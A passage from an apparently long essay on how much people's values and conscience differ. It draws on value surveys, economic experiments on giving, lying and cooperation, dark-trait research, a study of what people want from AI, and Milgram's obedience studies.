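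*People from different countries, age groups and with different formal education level*, a Science Trends summary of this research, reports that countries were the least similar of the groups compared. Even so, in its example, about 86 percent of British answers had a match among Polish ones. Wolf's *Leavers and Remainers after the Brexit referendum* reports an average overlap of 90 percent between people who voted to leave the European Union and people who voted to stay. The overlap was still above 50 percent on the questions that divided them most, such as prejudice against immigrants.

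These percentages are less reassuring than they sound. If two groups' answers follow bell curves with the same spread and averages *d* standard deviations apart, the overlap is 2Φ(−*d*/2), with Φ as in the last section. The table applies this formula to two groups of equal size, and its last column gives the share of each group that scores above the midpoint between the two averages.

| Overlap | Gap between averages | Variance between the groups | Above the midpoint |
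|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 standard deviations | 1.6% | 45% and 55% |
| 86% | 0.35 standard deviations | 3.0% | 43% and 57% |
| 50% | 1.35 standard deviations | 31% | 25% and 75% |

Suppose that two countries' scores on a value overlap by 90 percent, and each country holds a referendum in which people vote yes if they score above the midpoint between the two averages. One country votes yes by 55 to 45 and the other votes no by the same margin. The countries end up with opposite laws, although the difference between them accounts for less than 2 percent of the variance in scores. The difference is proportionally larger at the extremes. About 2.3 percent of people in the lower-scoring country score at least two standard deviations above its average, while 4.0 percent of people in the other country score that high.

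Basic values also predict votes rather weakly. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen's *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* compared the values of 20,464 people with the positions of the parties they voted for. Values shared 8 percent of their variance with how liberal or traditional the party was on cultural questions, and 4 percent with how left-wing or right-wing it was on economic ones. These are correlations of about 0.28 and 0.20, in the same range as Mischel's "personality coefficient". This fits Scott Alexander's suspicion that political opponents mostly don't have fundamentally different values, at least if "values" means priorities as general as Schwartz's.

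### What a small difference between countries leaves open

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared values across countries using three questionnaires, one given to students and teachers in 67 countries and the other two to representative samples in 19 and 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries, and concluded that strong claims about culture determining people's values are wrong. Only conformity seemed to be a value on which people agreed within countries but differed between them.

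They also ruled out two ways the similarity might be an illusion. One was that people judge themselves against their compatriots, so that a fairly obedient person in a very obedient country reports being average. The other was that people in some countries simply prefer high or low numbers.

Other estimates of how much of the variance lies between countries range from about 2 to 36 percent, depending on the method and on what people are asked about. A small share counts against the idea that nations have their own values, but it isn't evidence that people are alike, because people in the same country can still differ greatly. If the share is 10 percent for some value, the typical difference between two random people from the same country is 95 percent as large as that between two random people from anywhere (the square root of 0.9).

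Those differences between neighbours may not be real, however, because some of the remaining 90 percent comes from people misreading a question, being in a bad mood or ticking a box at random. Researchers can find out how much by asking the same people again.

If researchers repeated the survey after a few weeks and the two sets of answers within each country had a correlation of 0.7, then 70 percent of the variance within countries would reflect lasting differences between people. This assumes that nobody's values changed and that the errors on the two occasions were unrelated. With 90 percent of all the variance lying within countries, lasting differences would make up 63 percent of the total and error 27 percent. If the correlation were 0.4, lasting differences would make up 36 percent and error 54 percent.

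Removing random error raises the share of the variance that lies between countries. With a retest correlation of 0.7, that share rises from 10 percent of all the variance to 14 percent of what remains (10 out of 73). With a correlation of 0.4, it rises to 22 percent (10 out of 46). Random errors nearly cancel out in the average of a thousand respondents, so they inflate the differences between individuals but barely affect the differences between countries. A bad translation shifts everyone's answers in one country together, so it inflates the differences between countries instead.

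A low retest correlation could also mean that people's values had changed, and a third survey can help separate change from error. Suppose answers correlate at 0.6 between successive years and at 0.45 over two years. Error alone wouldn't make the correlation fall as the gap gets longer, so some people's values must have changed. If the amount of error is the same each time, and each year's change doesn't depend on the last, the correlation without any change would be 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.45 = 0.8. So 20 percent of the variance in any one year is error, and people's underlying values have a correlation of 0.75 from one year to the next.

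Retesting has its own blind spot. Someone who always flatters himself in the same way will look perfectly consistent.

In a different check, Schwartz and Bardi randomly split the questions for each value into two sets, twenty times, and compared the importance of the ten values in the two sets. The average correlation was 0.82 after they corrected for the shorter questionnaires, so the common ranking doesn't depend much on which questions they chose. But this check used average ratings, so we can't tell from it whether an individual who puts universalism first today would do so next month.

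### Questions that divide countries

People's stated values are less similar when the questions are about particular ways of living. In the World Values Survey, answers about religion, sexuality and outsiders vary a lot between countries, while answers about economic values and the qualities people want in their children vary less.

Attitudes to homosexuality are among the clearest examples of differing values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite surveys in which majorities reject it across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa and in parts of Eurasia. Sixty-seven countries criminalize consensual sex between people of the same sex. Kazeev and Phan estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries where the majority rejects homosexuality, but that total includes adults who disagree with the majority.

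Kazeev and Phan also cite UNICEF's estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide, including majorities in some countries, think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly. The practice seems more common than the belief. UNICEF estimates that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, although that category is broader than physical punishment. Kazeev and Phan chose their examples to argue against training AI systems on whatever most people prefer, so the examples aren't a fair sample of human opinion. They are still relevant, because a parliament whose members all rank benevolence first can't use that agreement to decide whether parents may hit their children.

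Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), which used several decades of World Values Survey data, found that countries had diverged on values related to tolerance and self-expression, especially rich Western countries from the rest of the world. Countries in the same region had become more alike. These findings don't contradict the common ranking, which came from a different questionnaire and measured values at a single point in time. The divergence also doesn't necessarily mean that any country became less tolerant, since they could all have become more tolerant at different rates.

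In the Moral Machine, an online game, players from all over the world chose who should die when a self-driving car was about to crash, a question most of them had never had to consider. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) found that people generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries differed mostly in how strong these preferences were; the preference for the young, for example, was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The players were volunteers with internet access, and nobody knows how well choices in a game predict what people would want from a real car.

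Still, a difference in strength can reverse a decision. Suppose the car must hit either one child or two old people. Someone who values a child's life one and a half times as much as an old person's would save the old people, while someone who values it three times as much would save the child. They agree that the young should come first, and both would save one child over one old person, but a manufacturer can't program the car to satisfy both of them when there are two old people.

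### What benevolence covers and permits

Schwartz defines benevolence as concern for the people one is close to, and his questionnaire lets respondents decide who those people are. One respondent may think of her husband and children, another of everyone in his village or church. Concern for strangers counts as a separate value, universalism, so a person can get the highest possible score for benevolence without caring at all about people across the border.

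Benevolence includes both honesty and loyalty, which can also conflict. If a clerk's cousin applies for a permit, loyalty is a reason to move his application up the pile and honesty is a reason not to. Two clerks with identical benevolence scores could make opposite choices, and both could sincerely say they were being good.

More concrete questions can bring out such differences. When people in Brazil, India and Britain gave examples of what values such as freedom and creativity meant in practice, their examples differed somewhat between countries but varied more within each one. Translation alone therefore doesn't explain why people mean different things by the same word.

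Some of these disagreements are really about facts, and Alexander suspected the same of many political disagreements. One mother hits her son when he steals because she believes boys who escape punishment become criminals. Another believes hitting makes boys more violent. A third thinks a disobedient child deserves pain whether or not it improves him, so evidence about the effects of hitting wouldn't change her mind.

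One way to tell the mothers apart is to ask each what she would want if her belief turned out to be false. The first would presumably stop hitting her son if she thought it did no good, while the third wouldn't. Kazeev and Phan consider questions like this a real improvement on recording what people prefer now, but warn that people's existing beliefs also influence their answers. They cite research suggesting that people confuse moral claims with factual ones, and judge claims more probable when those claims suit their ideology. If the first mother believes that hitting works because she already approves of it, correcting her belief may only lead her to look for another reason to approve.

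Religious disagreements are hard to classify as differences in values or in factual beliefs. If someone objects to homosexuality because he believes God forbids it, his belief about what God wants could be true or false. In that sense he resembles Alexander's hijackers, who might have had fairly ordinary values and extraordinary beliefs. But no survey or experiment is likely to settle the matter for him, so his disagreement with a secular neighbour may last as long as a difference in values would. None of the surveys above measures how much disagreement would disappear if people agreed on the facts. Probably a substantial part of the disagreement about physical punishment would, since its effects on children can be studied, but the share is harder to guess for homosexuality.

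### What people want from AI

People can also use the same word but disagree about its meaning when they describe how an AI system should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers from people in 75 countries. The respondents had written a few sentences telling an AI language model how it should always behave and what it should avoid. The researchers sorted these requests into categories adapted from a list based on Schwartz's values.

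Forty-nine percent of respondents asked for truthfulness, and nobody asked for the opposite. No other quality reached 25 percent. Friendly helpfulness got 23 percent, usefulness and politeness 22 percent each, and keeping people safe 21 percent.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that different people want different things, but these percentages are weak evidence for that. The average answer was about 40 words long, and people who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted. Similarly, none of the 1,500 people asked for a forgiving AI, but that doesn't mean none of them would want one.

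Their evidence about what people meant by truthfulness is more interesting. Most simply asked for facts or accuracy, but those who went into detail wanted different things:

- Some wanted the AI to present every side and let users make up their own minds.
- Others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or the consensus of experts.
- A smaller group put their trust in procedures such as peer review and fact-checking.
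- Some wanted it to tell unpopular truths and ignore political correctness.

One answer can often satisfy all of these people, such as when someone asks for the boiling point of water. Their views conflict when most experts agree on something that many people reject. In one of the conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe, got factually correct replies and dismissed them as propaganda. He may have valued truth as much as anyone, but he disagreed with the experts about vaccines, and probably about whom to trust. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how many people held each view of truth, so it's hard to tell how common such conflicts would be.

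People asked for opposite things on two other matters. Of the 229 respondents who mentioned how human the AI should seem, 131 wanted it to be humanlike, 76 didn't, and 22 had mixed feelings. Some hoped for warmth and emotional support, while others found a humanlike AI creepy or worried that it would replace human relationships. Of the 162 who mentioned restrictions on what the AI may say, 106 were in favour, 38 were against, and 18 were in between. Opponents often called the restrictions censorship.

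The sample consisted of English-speaking online workers, few of them from poorer countries. Sorting their answers also took some judgement, and two people who independently sorted a tenth of them showed moderate agreement (kappa = 0.49). The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but people clearly did ask for opposite things.

The dispute over restrictions is harder to resolve than the one over humanlike behaviour. Users can mostly choose for themselves whether their AI is chatty or cold. But if an AI will tell anyone how to make a weapon, other people bear the risk, and they can't protect themselves by changing their own settings. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call this disagreement "ultimately moral, not empirical". That seems too strong, because people on both sides also make factual claims about what restrictions do. One opponent of restrictions wrote that a frank book about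 suicide had reduced their own suicidal thoughts, and complained that an AI had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Researchers could test whether such refusals protect people, though the answer wouldn't settle how much risk to others is acceptable.

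## How much do people differ when decency costs them something?

People can say in a survey that honesty is extremely important without giving anything up for it. Experimental economists get around this by handing out real money and letting people keep more of it if they are selfish or dishonest. Everyone in an experiment faces the same rules and rewards, so any difference in what they do has to come from the participants. That difference may not reflect their values, since some of them may have misunderstood the instructions.

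### Giving money to a stranger

In the simplest of these experiments, the *dictator game*, one participant gets a sum of money and decides how much to give an anonymous stranger, who has no say. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) is a meta-analysis of the published experiments. It found that participants gave away an average of 28 cents of every dollar, according to *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016).

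That average would be the same whether everyone gave 28 cents or 56 people in 100 gave half and the other 44 gave nothing. In practice, the most common choice is to keep everything, and the next most common is to split the money equally. Other gifts are spread out between those two, and a few people give the whole sum away.

The size of a gift depends on the choices available as well as on how much the giver cares about the stranger. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and confirmed his results with one important exception. Engel had found no significant effect from letting the dictator also take money from the stranger, but they found that this option made people give considerably less. Perhaps some people give a dollar to avoid making the meanest choice available, and feel less need to give when they could have taken money instead. Still, people who face the same choices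 give very different amounts.

### Lying when nobody can check

Abeler and colleagues collected data from 90 studies in which 44,390 people in 47 countries could lie for money without any risk of getting caught. More than half of the participants were students, and the others included children, bankers and nuns. In a typical study, a participant rolls a die in private, tells the experimenter the number and receives a payment that depends on it. Someone who cared only about money would always report the best-paid number.

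On the researchers' scale, reports would have averaged about 0 if everyone had told the truth and 1 if everyone had claimed the top payment. The actual average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

In a coin-toss experiment, an average of 0.234 would mean that about 62 percent of people reported the winning side, when we would expect only 50 percent to have tossed it. If no winners pretended to have lost, the extra 12 percent lied, and they made up 23 percent of those who lost the toss. But with only one toss per person, we can't tell who lied. The result would be the same if 23 percent of people always lied when they lost or if everyone lied about 23 percent of their losses.

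With a six-sided die, people reported every number, but they reported the better-paid numbers more often. In almost all the experiments, they also reported the second-highest-paying number more than a sixth of the time, so some people apparently lied but did not claim the maximum.

The amount of money at stake ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars but made surprisingly little difference. In studies that varied the stakes, each extra dollar raised the average report by only 0.003. Over 50 dollars that comes to 0.15, which in a coin toss would mean that another 15 percent of the losers lied. When different studies are compared with each other, average reports are slightly lower where the stakes are higher.

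Some people lie for almost nothing, most wouldn't lie for 50 dollars, and rather few are in between. The bell curve from the clerks example fits this badly because it implies that hardly anyone would lie for a few cents. People's moral costs could still form a continuum, but it would have to stretch from less than a cent to far more than any of these experiments paid.

People are honest partly because they want to appear honest, not only because of conscience. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to separate the possible motives. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the high or the low payment. When the researchers raised the share of high-paying draws from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who lied about a low draw rose by almost 30 percentage points. A claim to have drawn the high payment is more suspicious when only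 one draw in ten pays it. People also lied less when a computer made the draw and the researchers could look up the result, even though a double-blind procedure protected participants from any later consequences.

Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest. Only the wish to be honest is conscience in the strict sense, since it would remain even if nobody could suspect anything. What participants expected others to do didn't seem to matter. The researchers shifted some participants' beliefs about how often others claimed the high payment by more than 20 percentage points, and this had no significant effect on what they reported themselves. (The others were strangers, however, and a clerk may care more about what his colleagues do.)

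Countries differed only modestly. Adding the participant's country to Abeler and colleagues' main statistical model raised the share of variance the model explained from 37 to 46 percent, after adjusting for the larger number of variables. In 2018, Armin Falk and colleagues reported a similar pattern from the Global Preference Survey, which measured altruism, trust, reciprocity and other preferences in dozens of countries. Averages differed substantially between countries, but people in the same country differed even more. The survey's questions had predicted choices with real money in earlier experiments, but answering them cost the respondents nothing, so the survey is weaker evidence on this point than the die rolls.

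### Paying into a common pot

Much of everyday decency involves contributing to a group, such as by paying taxes or doing one's share of the work. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, studied a small version of this with 44 students in Zurich. They put the students in groups of four and gave each 20 tokens, worth real money, to keep or put into a common pot.

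Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so contributing one cost the giver 0.6 and brought the other three 1.2 in total. If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 tokens. If one kept everything while the other three contributed everything, the one who kept everything ended up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

Each student first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. Then the students filled in a table of how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group had to follow their table, so the answers could cost them money. The students played the game only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

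| Type | Students | What their table looked like | Average contribution without knowing the others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 22 | Gave more when the others gave more | 8.4 tokens |
| Free rider | 13 | Gave nothing, whatever the others gave | 2.0 tokens |
| Hump-shaped | 6 | Matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less | 9.0 tokens |
| Other | 3 | Always gave one token, or followed no clear pattern | 12.7 tokens |

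Even the conditional cooperators leaned towards keeping their money. Only 12 percent of the entries in their tables were higher than the contribution the student was responding to, and just four students matched the others' contributions exactly.

The pattern has held up beyond the original 44 students. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined data from 17 replications, with more than 7,000 observations in total. Researchers had sometimes used different criteria to sort people into types, so Thöni and Volk applied one refined set of definitions to all the data. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and people who contributed regardless of what others did were very rare.

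When people play repeatedly, contributions usually fall from round to round, and Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that the mixture of types explains this. Suppose three members of a group of four each contribute the average of what the others gave in the previous round, and the fourth never contributes. The three start at 10 tokens. In the second round, each gives 6.7, because the others gave 10, 10 and 0. They each give 4.4 in the third round and 1.3 in the sixth. Without the free rider, they would have kept giving 10.

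If 30 percent of people are free riders, about three quarters of randomly formed groups of four contain at least one. So an ordinary amount of variation between people can ruin cooperation in most groups, at least when members can't punish free riders. The variation also becomes hard to see, because someone who watched only the sixth round would see four people giving almost nothing and might conclude that they all had the same values.

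### Are the differences stable?

If a student who gives nothing today would cooperate tomorrow for no particular reason, then the types in the table are weak evidence of anyone's values. Some of the pattern is probably noise. The management summary of *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* attributes at least 40 percent of the average tendency to give more when others give more to factors such as confusion and anchoring, which here means writing down a number close to the one a person has just seen. Most of the rest came from a dislike of unequal outcomes, some from conformity, and very little from a wish to repay kindness. The estimate assumes that the effects of these causes simply add up.

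Confusion is a less likely explanation for the Zurich students, who had all answered ten questions about the payoffs correctly. They also filled in almost the same tables again in a questionnaire after the experiment. But the questionnaire came only a few minutes later, and anchoring could have affected both sets of answers.

*The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022) reviews studies with longer gaps. Volk and colleagues tested the same people three times over five months, and half chose the same type of strategy every time. If people had picked a type at random each time, in the proportions found in Zurich, only about 16 percent would have chosen the same one all three times. In a study by Muller and colleagues, 37 percent stuck to one strategy through five repetitions, compared with about 3 percent expected by chance.

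Some differences between people last, but many people change. The result over five months would fit a population in which two people in five never change and the rest choose at random, or one in which everyone is moderately consistent. In two other studies in the review, conditional cooperation became less common with repetition, which suggests that people learn something or tire of cooperating.

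People also change their strategies when the payoffs change, and this needn't be noise. Gächter and colleagues recruited 138 Americans online for eight versions of a *sequential prisoner's dilemma*, in which one player moves first. If the first player cooperates, the second can cooperate too, and both get 500 points. If the second player defects instead, they get 600 or 800 points and the first gets between 20 and 180, depending on the version. The participants decided in advance what they would do as the second player in every version, and they learned nothing about the other player's choices until the end.

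Only 26 percent kept one strategy in all eight versions. Half of these always defected, and the other half always cooperated if the first player did. The remaining 74 percent generally cooperated less when defecting earned them more, and cooperated more when defecting would do the other player more harm.

A person with completely stable values could behave like this. In a model by Fehr and Schmidt (1999), people dislike ending up ahead of someone else. Suppose a person gives up *β* points' worth of satisfaction for every point by which they are ahead. If defecting brings them *T* points and leaves the other player with *S*, it is worth *T* − *β*(*T* − *S*) to them, compared with 500 for cooperating. They therefore cooperate if

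*β* > (*T* − 500)/(*T* − *S*).

In the eight versions, the right-hand side ranges from 0.17 to 0.48. Someone with a *β* of 0.3 would cooperate in the four versions where defecting earns 600 points and defect in the four where it earns 800. An observer might call that person fickle, although *β* never changed. Someone with a *β* of 0.1 would always defect, and someone with a *β* of 0.5 would always cooperate.

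The same model predicts that dictators with a *β* above 0.5 will split the money equally and that all others will keep everything. That would explain why gifts bunch at those two points, but not why some people give something in between.

Gächter and colleagues warn that someone who free rides in one game may be a conditional cooperator in another with different payoffs. So it is misleading to say that 30 percent of people "are" free riders. Those people did not care enough about others to give up 0.6 tokens so that three strangers would gain a total of 1.2. Some of them would presumably have contributed if it had cost them less.

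People behave somewhat consistently across games. Gächter and colleagues cite two studies in which people who cooperated conditionally in a sequential prisoner's dilemma also did so in a public goods game. But these tasks are similar, and neither tests whether generous people are also honest.

*The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of 565 experiments by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, found that how much people cheat depends on the structure of the task. The experiments were of four kinds. Some used dice or coins, and in others participants reported how many puzzles they had solved or gave another player advice that could be false. Hertwig said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying* that dishonesty "is not simply an individual characteristic" but interacts with the circumstances. This is what the moral-cost model predicts, and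 it is compatible with large and lasting differences between people. To measure those differences, researchers have to give the same people several different tasks.

### People with little conscience

Psychologists have also studied the low end of the range by measuring four *dark traits*. *Psychopathy* combines callousness and a lack of guilt with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. *Narcissism* combines self-importance, entitlement and a readiness to exploit people. *Machiavellianism* is the strategic use of others for one's own ends, and *sadism* is enjoyment of others' suffering. People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others, so some researchers have proposed a single underlying factor, called D.

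*What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark traits and their long-term dangers, estimates that psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect "at least ~2%" of the general population. These figures depend a good deal on how researchers measure each trait and what cutoff they use.

In the best-known test for psychopathy, Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, a trained assessor scores a person using an interview and official records. Other tests are questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. A callous accountant with no criminal record might score fairly low on the checklist, because it counts antisocial behaviour, but high for psychopathy on a questionnaire about empathy and guilt, if he answered honestly.

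The choice of criteria can greatly change how many people count as psychopaths. Suppose that callousness and impulsiveness both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. If psychopaths are defined as the most callous 10 percent of people, the prevalence is 10 percent. In the same population, it falls to 3 percent if the definition requires being in the top 10 percent for both traits, and rises to 17 percent if being in the top 10 percent for either is enough.

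Researchers who agree on an instrument still have to choose a cut-off. *What is malevolence?* describes the usual ones as relatively arbitrary, because dark traits are matters of degree and most people have them to some extent. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off two standard deviations above the average classifies 2.3 percent of people as psychopaths. Raising it by a quarter of a standard deviation reduces this to 1.2 percent, and lowering it by the same amount increases it to 4.0 percent. The people themselves are the same under each cut-off, and those just above and just below the line are nearly identical.

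Self-reports are also unreliable because people high in dark traits tend to conceal them. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist who wrote the first clinical description of psychopathy, believed that psychopaths couldn't see themselves as others do. The essay cites more recent studies in which people had at least partial insight into their dark traits. In one, even people with relatively high levels of these traits rated them as more unlikeable than likeable. So questionnaires are somewhat informative, but they probably miss some of the people they are meant to find.

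They may also include people who are merely angry. In an analysis of more than 37,000 people's answers to an online survey about D, over 16 percent agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. That is far more than anyone's estimate of how common psychopathy is. Some respondents may have been thinking of a particular murderer or an abusive former husband. The respondents had also chosen to take a survey about dark traits, and agreeing had no consequences for them. In the essay's judgement, about 3 percent of those who took the surveys gave sets of answers that would be worrying in someone with great influence over advanced AI, though a stricter or more lenient reader could easily have arrived at a different figure.

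### Who counts as ordinary?

People who say that humans share nearly the same values usually mean ordinary people, not psychopaths. Excluding psychopaths seems reasonable, but how much it helps the claim depends on how tempting it is to behave badly.

The clerks' moral costs average 100, with a standard deviation of 30. Suppose we set aside the 2.3 percent whose moral costs are below 40 and call the rest ordinary. The table shows what share would take the bribe.

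| Net gain | All clerks | Ordinary clerks only |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.3% | 0% |
| 70 | 15.9% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 48.8% |
| 160 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

At a net gain of 40, no ordinary clerk takes the bribe, but only because we defined the exceptions as the clerks who would take it at that price. At a net gain of 100, excluding them makes almost no difference. The ordinary clerks still split nearly in half over whether to take the bribe, because their consciences differ.

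A defender of the claim could respond by narrowing the definition of "ordinary". If clerks also had to turn down a net gain of 70 to count as ordinary, that would exclude 15.9 percent of them. No ordinary clerk would then accept 70, but 41 percent of those who remained would accept 100. The defender could keep narrowing the definition until only clerks who refuse every bribe were left. The claim that ordinary people have much the same conscience would then be true, but we could infer nothing from it about the clerks the builder actually meets.

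To avoid this circularity, researchers need to decide who is ordinary before they see how people behave, using separate evidence such as a questionnaire with a fixed cut-off. They can then measure how much the ordinary people differ. Nobody seems to have done exactly this with the public goods game, but we can roughly estimate the result. If 2 percent of people are psychopaths, we would expect about one among the 44 students in Zurich. Even if that student was a free rider, 12 of the other 43, or 28 percent, gave nothing no matter how much the others gave, while about half gave more when the others did.

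Most free riders would not count as psychopaths under any cut-off close to those psychologists use. These students withheld some tokens from strangers in a game, which is far from cruelty, and they may all have been unwilling to hurt anyone. The experiments involve small sums and mild harms, so they could miss a strong shared reluctance to do serious harm. But they are evidence against the idea that, apart from a few psychopaths, people are about equally willing to make sacrifices for others.

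People with very little conscience are also easier to leave out of an argument than to keep out of a workplace. If they make up 2 percent of the population and nobody can reliably identify them, an office of five randomly chosen people has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one, and a company of a hundred has about an 87 percent chance.

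## How far can authority and group pressure move ordinary people?

The students who kept their tokens in the Zurich experiment did strangers very little harm. In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether ordinary people would do a stranger far more harm because a scientist told them to. He ran more than twenty versions of the experiment, most of them at Yale University. The results are some of the best evidence that circumstances can get decent people to hurt others, but they also show that people in the same circumstances behaved differently.

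Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience Studies*, describes the version that became standard. A volunteer, paid $4.50, arrived for what he thought was a study of whether punishment improves learning. A rigged draw made him the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". A second actor, playing the experimenter, strapped the learner into a chair and seated the teacher in the next room, in front of 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. The teacher tested the learner's memory and had to give a shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch every time.

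The shocks were fake and the learner's cries came from a tape. He complained about his heart at 150 volts, screamed from 300 and went silent after 345. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue, using up to four set phrases, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on." Milgram counted people as obedient if they went to 450 volts, and 65 percent did.

That figure depends heavily on how Milgram designed the experiment. He wanted a high rate of obedience in his first official experiment and adjusted the procedure in pilot studies to get one. In one pilot, the teacher could neither see nor hear the learner, and nearly everyone went to the end. Milgram then had the learner kick the wall, because he couldn't compare people if they all obeyed.

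### What the variations show

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) counts how many people obeyed in each version of Milgram's experiment, using his records. The table gives about half of its results.

| What happened in this version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the participant read out the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
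| Standard version | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| The learner was in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The experimenter left and gave a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| One experimenter said to stop and another said to go on | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers refused to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
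| The participant chose the shock levels | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Across the 21 versions of Milgram's experiment that Haslam and colleagues analysed, 323 of 740 people obeyed, or 43.6 percent. Eight features of the situation independently predicted obedience. The strongest was whether the experimenter explicitly told people to raise the shocks, followed by whether fellow teachers refused. Moving the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in an industrial town made no significant difference, and neither did the participants' sex.

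Hardly anyone seems to have wanted to hurt the learner. When participants chose the shock level themselves, only one in 40 went to 450 volts. Haslam and colleagues also left out two versions in which participants would have had to defy the experimenter to continue, and all 40 of those participants stopped. These results support the claim that ordinary people share a reluctance to do serious harm.

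But they didn't all give in to the same pressure. In 16 of the 21 versions, at least a fifth of the participants went to the end and at least a fifth refused. From the counts for all 21 versions, we can calculate that differences between versions account for about 23 percent of the variance in who obeyed. The other 77 percent lies between people in the same version. (As with the clerks, these shares depend on which situations Milgram happened to choose.)

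Because each person took part only once, the 77 percent combines differences in people's consciences with differences in what they believed and how hard the experimenter pushed them, as well as luck. Small gaps in the table don't mean much. Two versions differed only in which actors played the experimenter and the learner, and 26 of 40 people obeyed in one but 20 of 40 in the other. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, though not the gap between 37 and 1.

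### Who refused?

Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, combined eight of the versions and found that people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be let out. Refusal wasn't associated with his increasingly loud expressions of pain. Perhaps the people who refused cared less about how much the shocks hurt than about whether the learner still agreed to take part.

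Personality has not predicted well who refuses. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) lists eleven traits that psychologists have considered, including empathy, religiousness and authoritarianism. Jerry Burger measured empathy and desire for control in a 2009 replication that stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. FORRT's open textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority* describes the effects of both as absent or very small. In a French replication staged as a television game show, Laurent Bègue and colleagues found that agreeable and conscientious people gave stronger shocks, possibly because such people find it especially hard to tell the person in charge that they are leaving.

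None of this rules out lasting differences in conscience among the participants. A trait usually predicts a single act poorly, and nobody observed these people under orders a second time.

Participants' beliefs about the shocks seem to have mattered more. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who didn't. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, reports that the researchers had 656 questionnaires, and that believers were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter.

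Interviews recorded just after the sessions support the same conclusion. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that Hollander and Turowetz studied how 46 people who had gone to the end explained why they did so. Seventy-two percent said at least once that the learner hadn't really been harmed. One said the experimenter would have stopped him if it had been serious. These explanations may be unreliable, because participants who had just heard the learner scream had good reason to say they never believed he was being hurt.

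Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reject the idea that Milgram's participants obeyed because they didn't believe the shocks were real. In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they report that participants overwhelmingly told Milgram they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people would get so upset over shocks they knew were fake.

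Some of this disagreement may arise because the two sides define belief differently. Milgram reported that 80 percent of participants either fully believed the shocks were real or thought they probably were. Perry and colleagues compared those who fully believed with everyone else, which put people who thought the shocks were probably real among the doubters.

Doubt about whether the shocks are real could also lead people with the same conscience to act differently. Suppose two participants would each need 100 euros to give a shock they knew was real, but one thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is real and the other thinks 40 percent. If their reluctance is proportional to that chance, they would need 90 and 40 euros. If the experimenter's pressure moves each of them as much as 60 euros would, the first stops and the second goes on.

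The second participant is still accepting a 40 percent chance of hurting someone. Russell and a co-author, Gregory, argue that the experiment measured this willingness to put the learner at risk, since nobody who continued could be certain what was happening behind the wall. One man whose friend was the learner said he didn't believe the shocks were real, but refused to continue because he couldn't take the chance. Their argument seems a good answer to the claim that the experiments show nothing, but it also makes the result less disturbing, because it is easier to run a risk you think is small than to torture a man you are sure is in agony.

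The experimenter didn't treat everybody alike either. Russell cites archival work showing that the experimenter often departed from his script and told one woman to continue 26 times.

### Why did the others go on?

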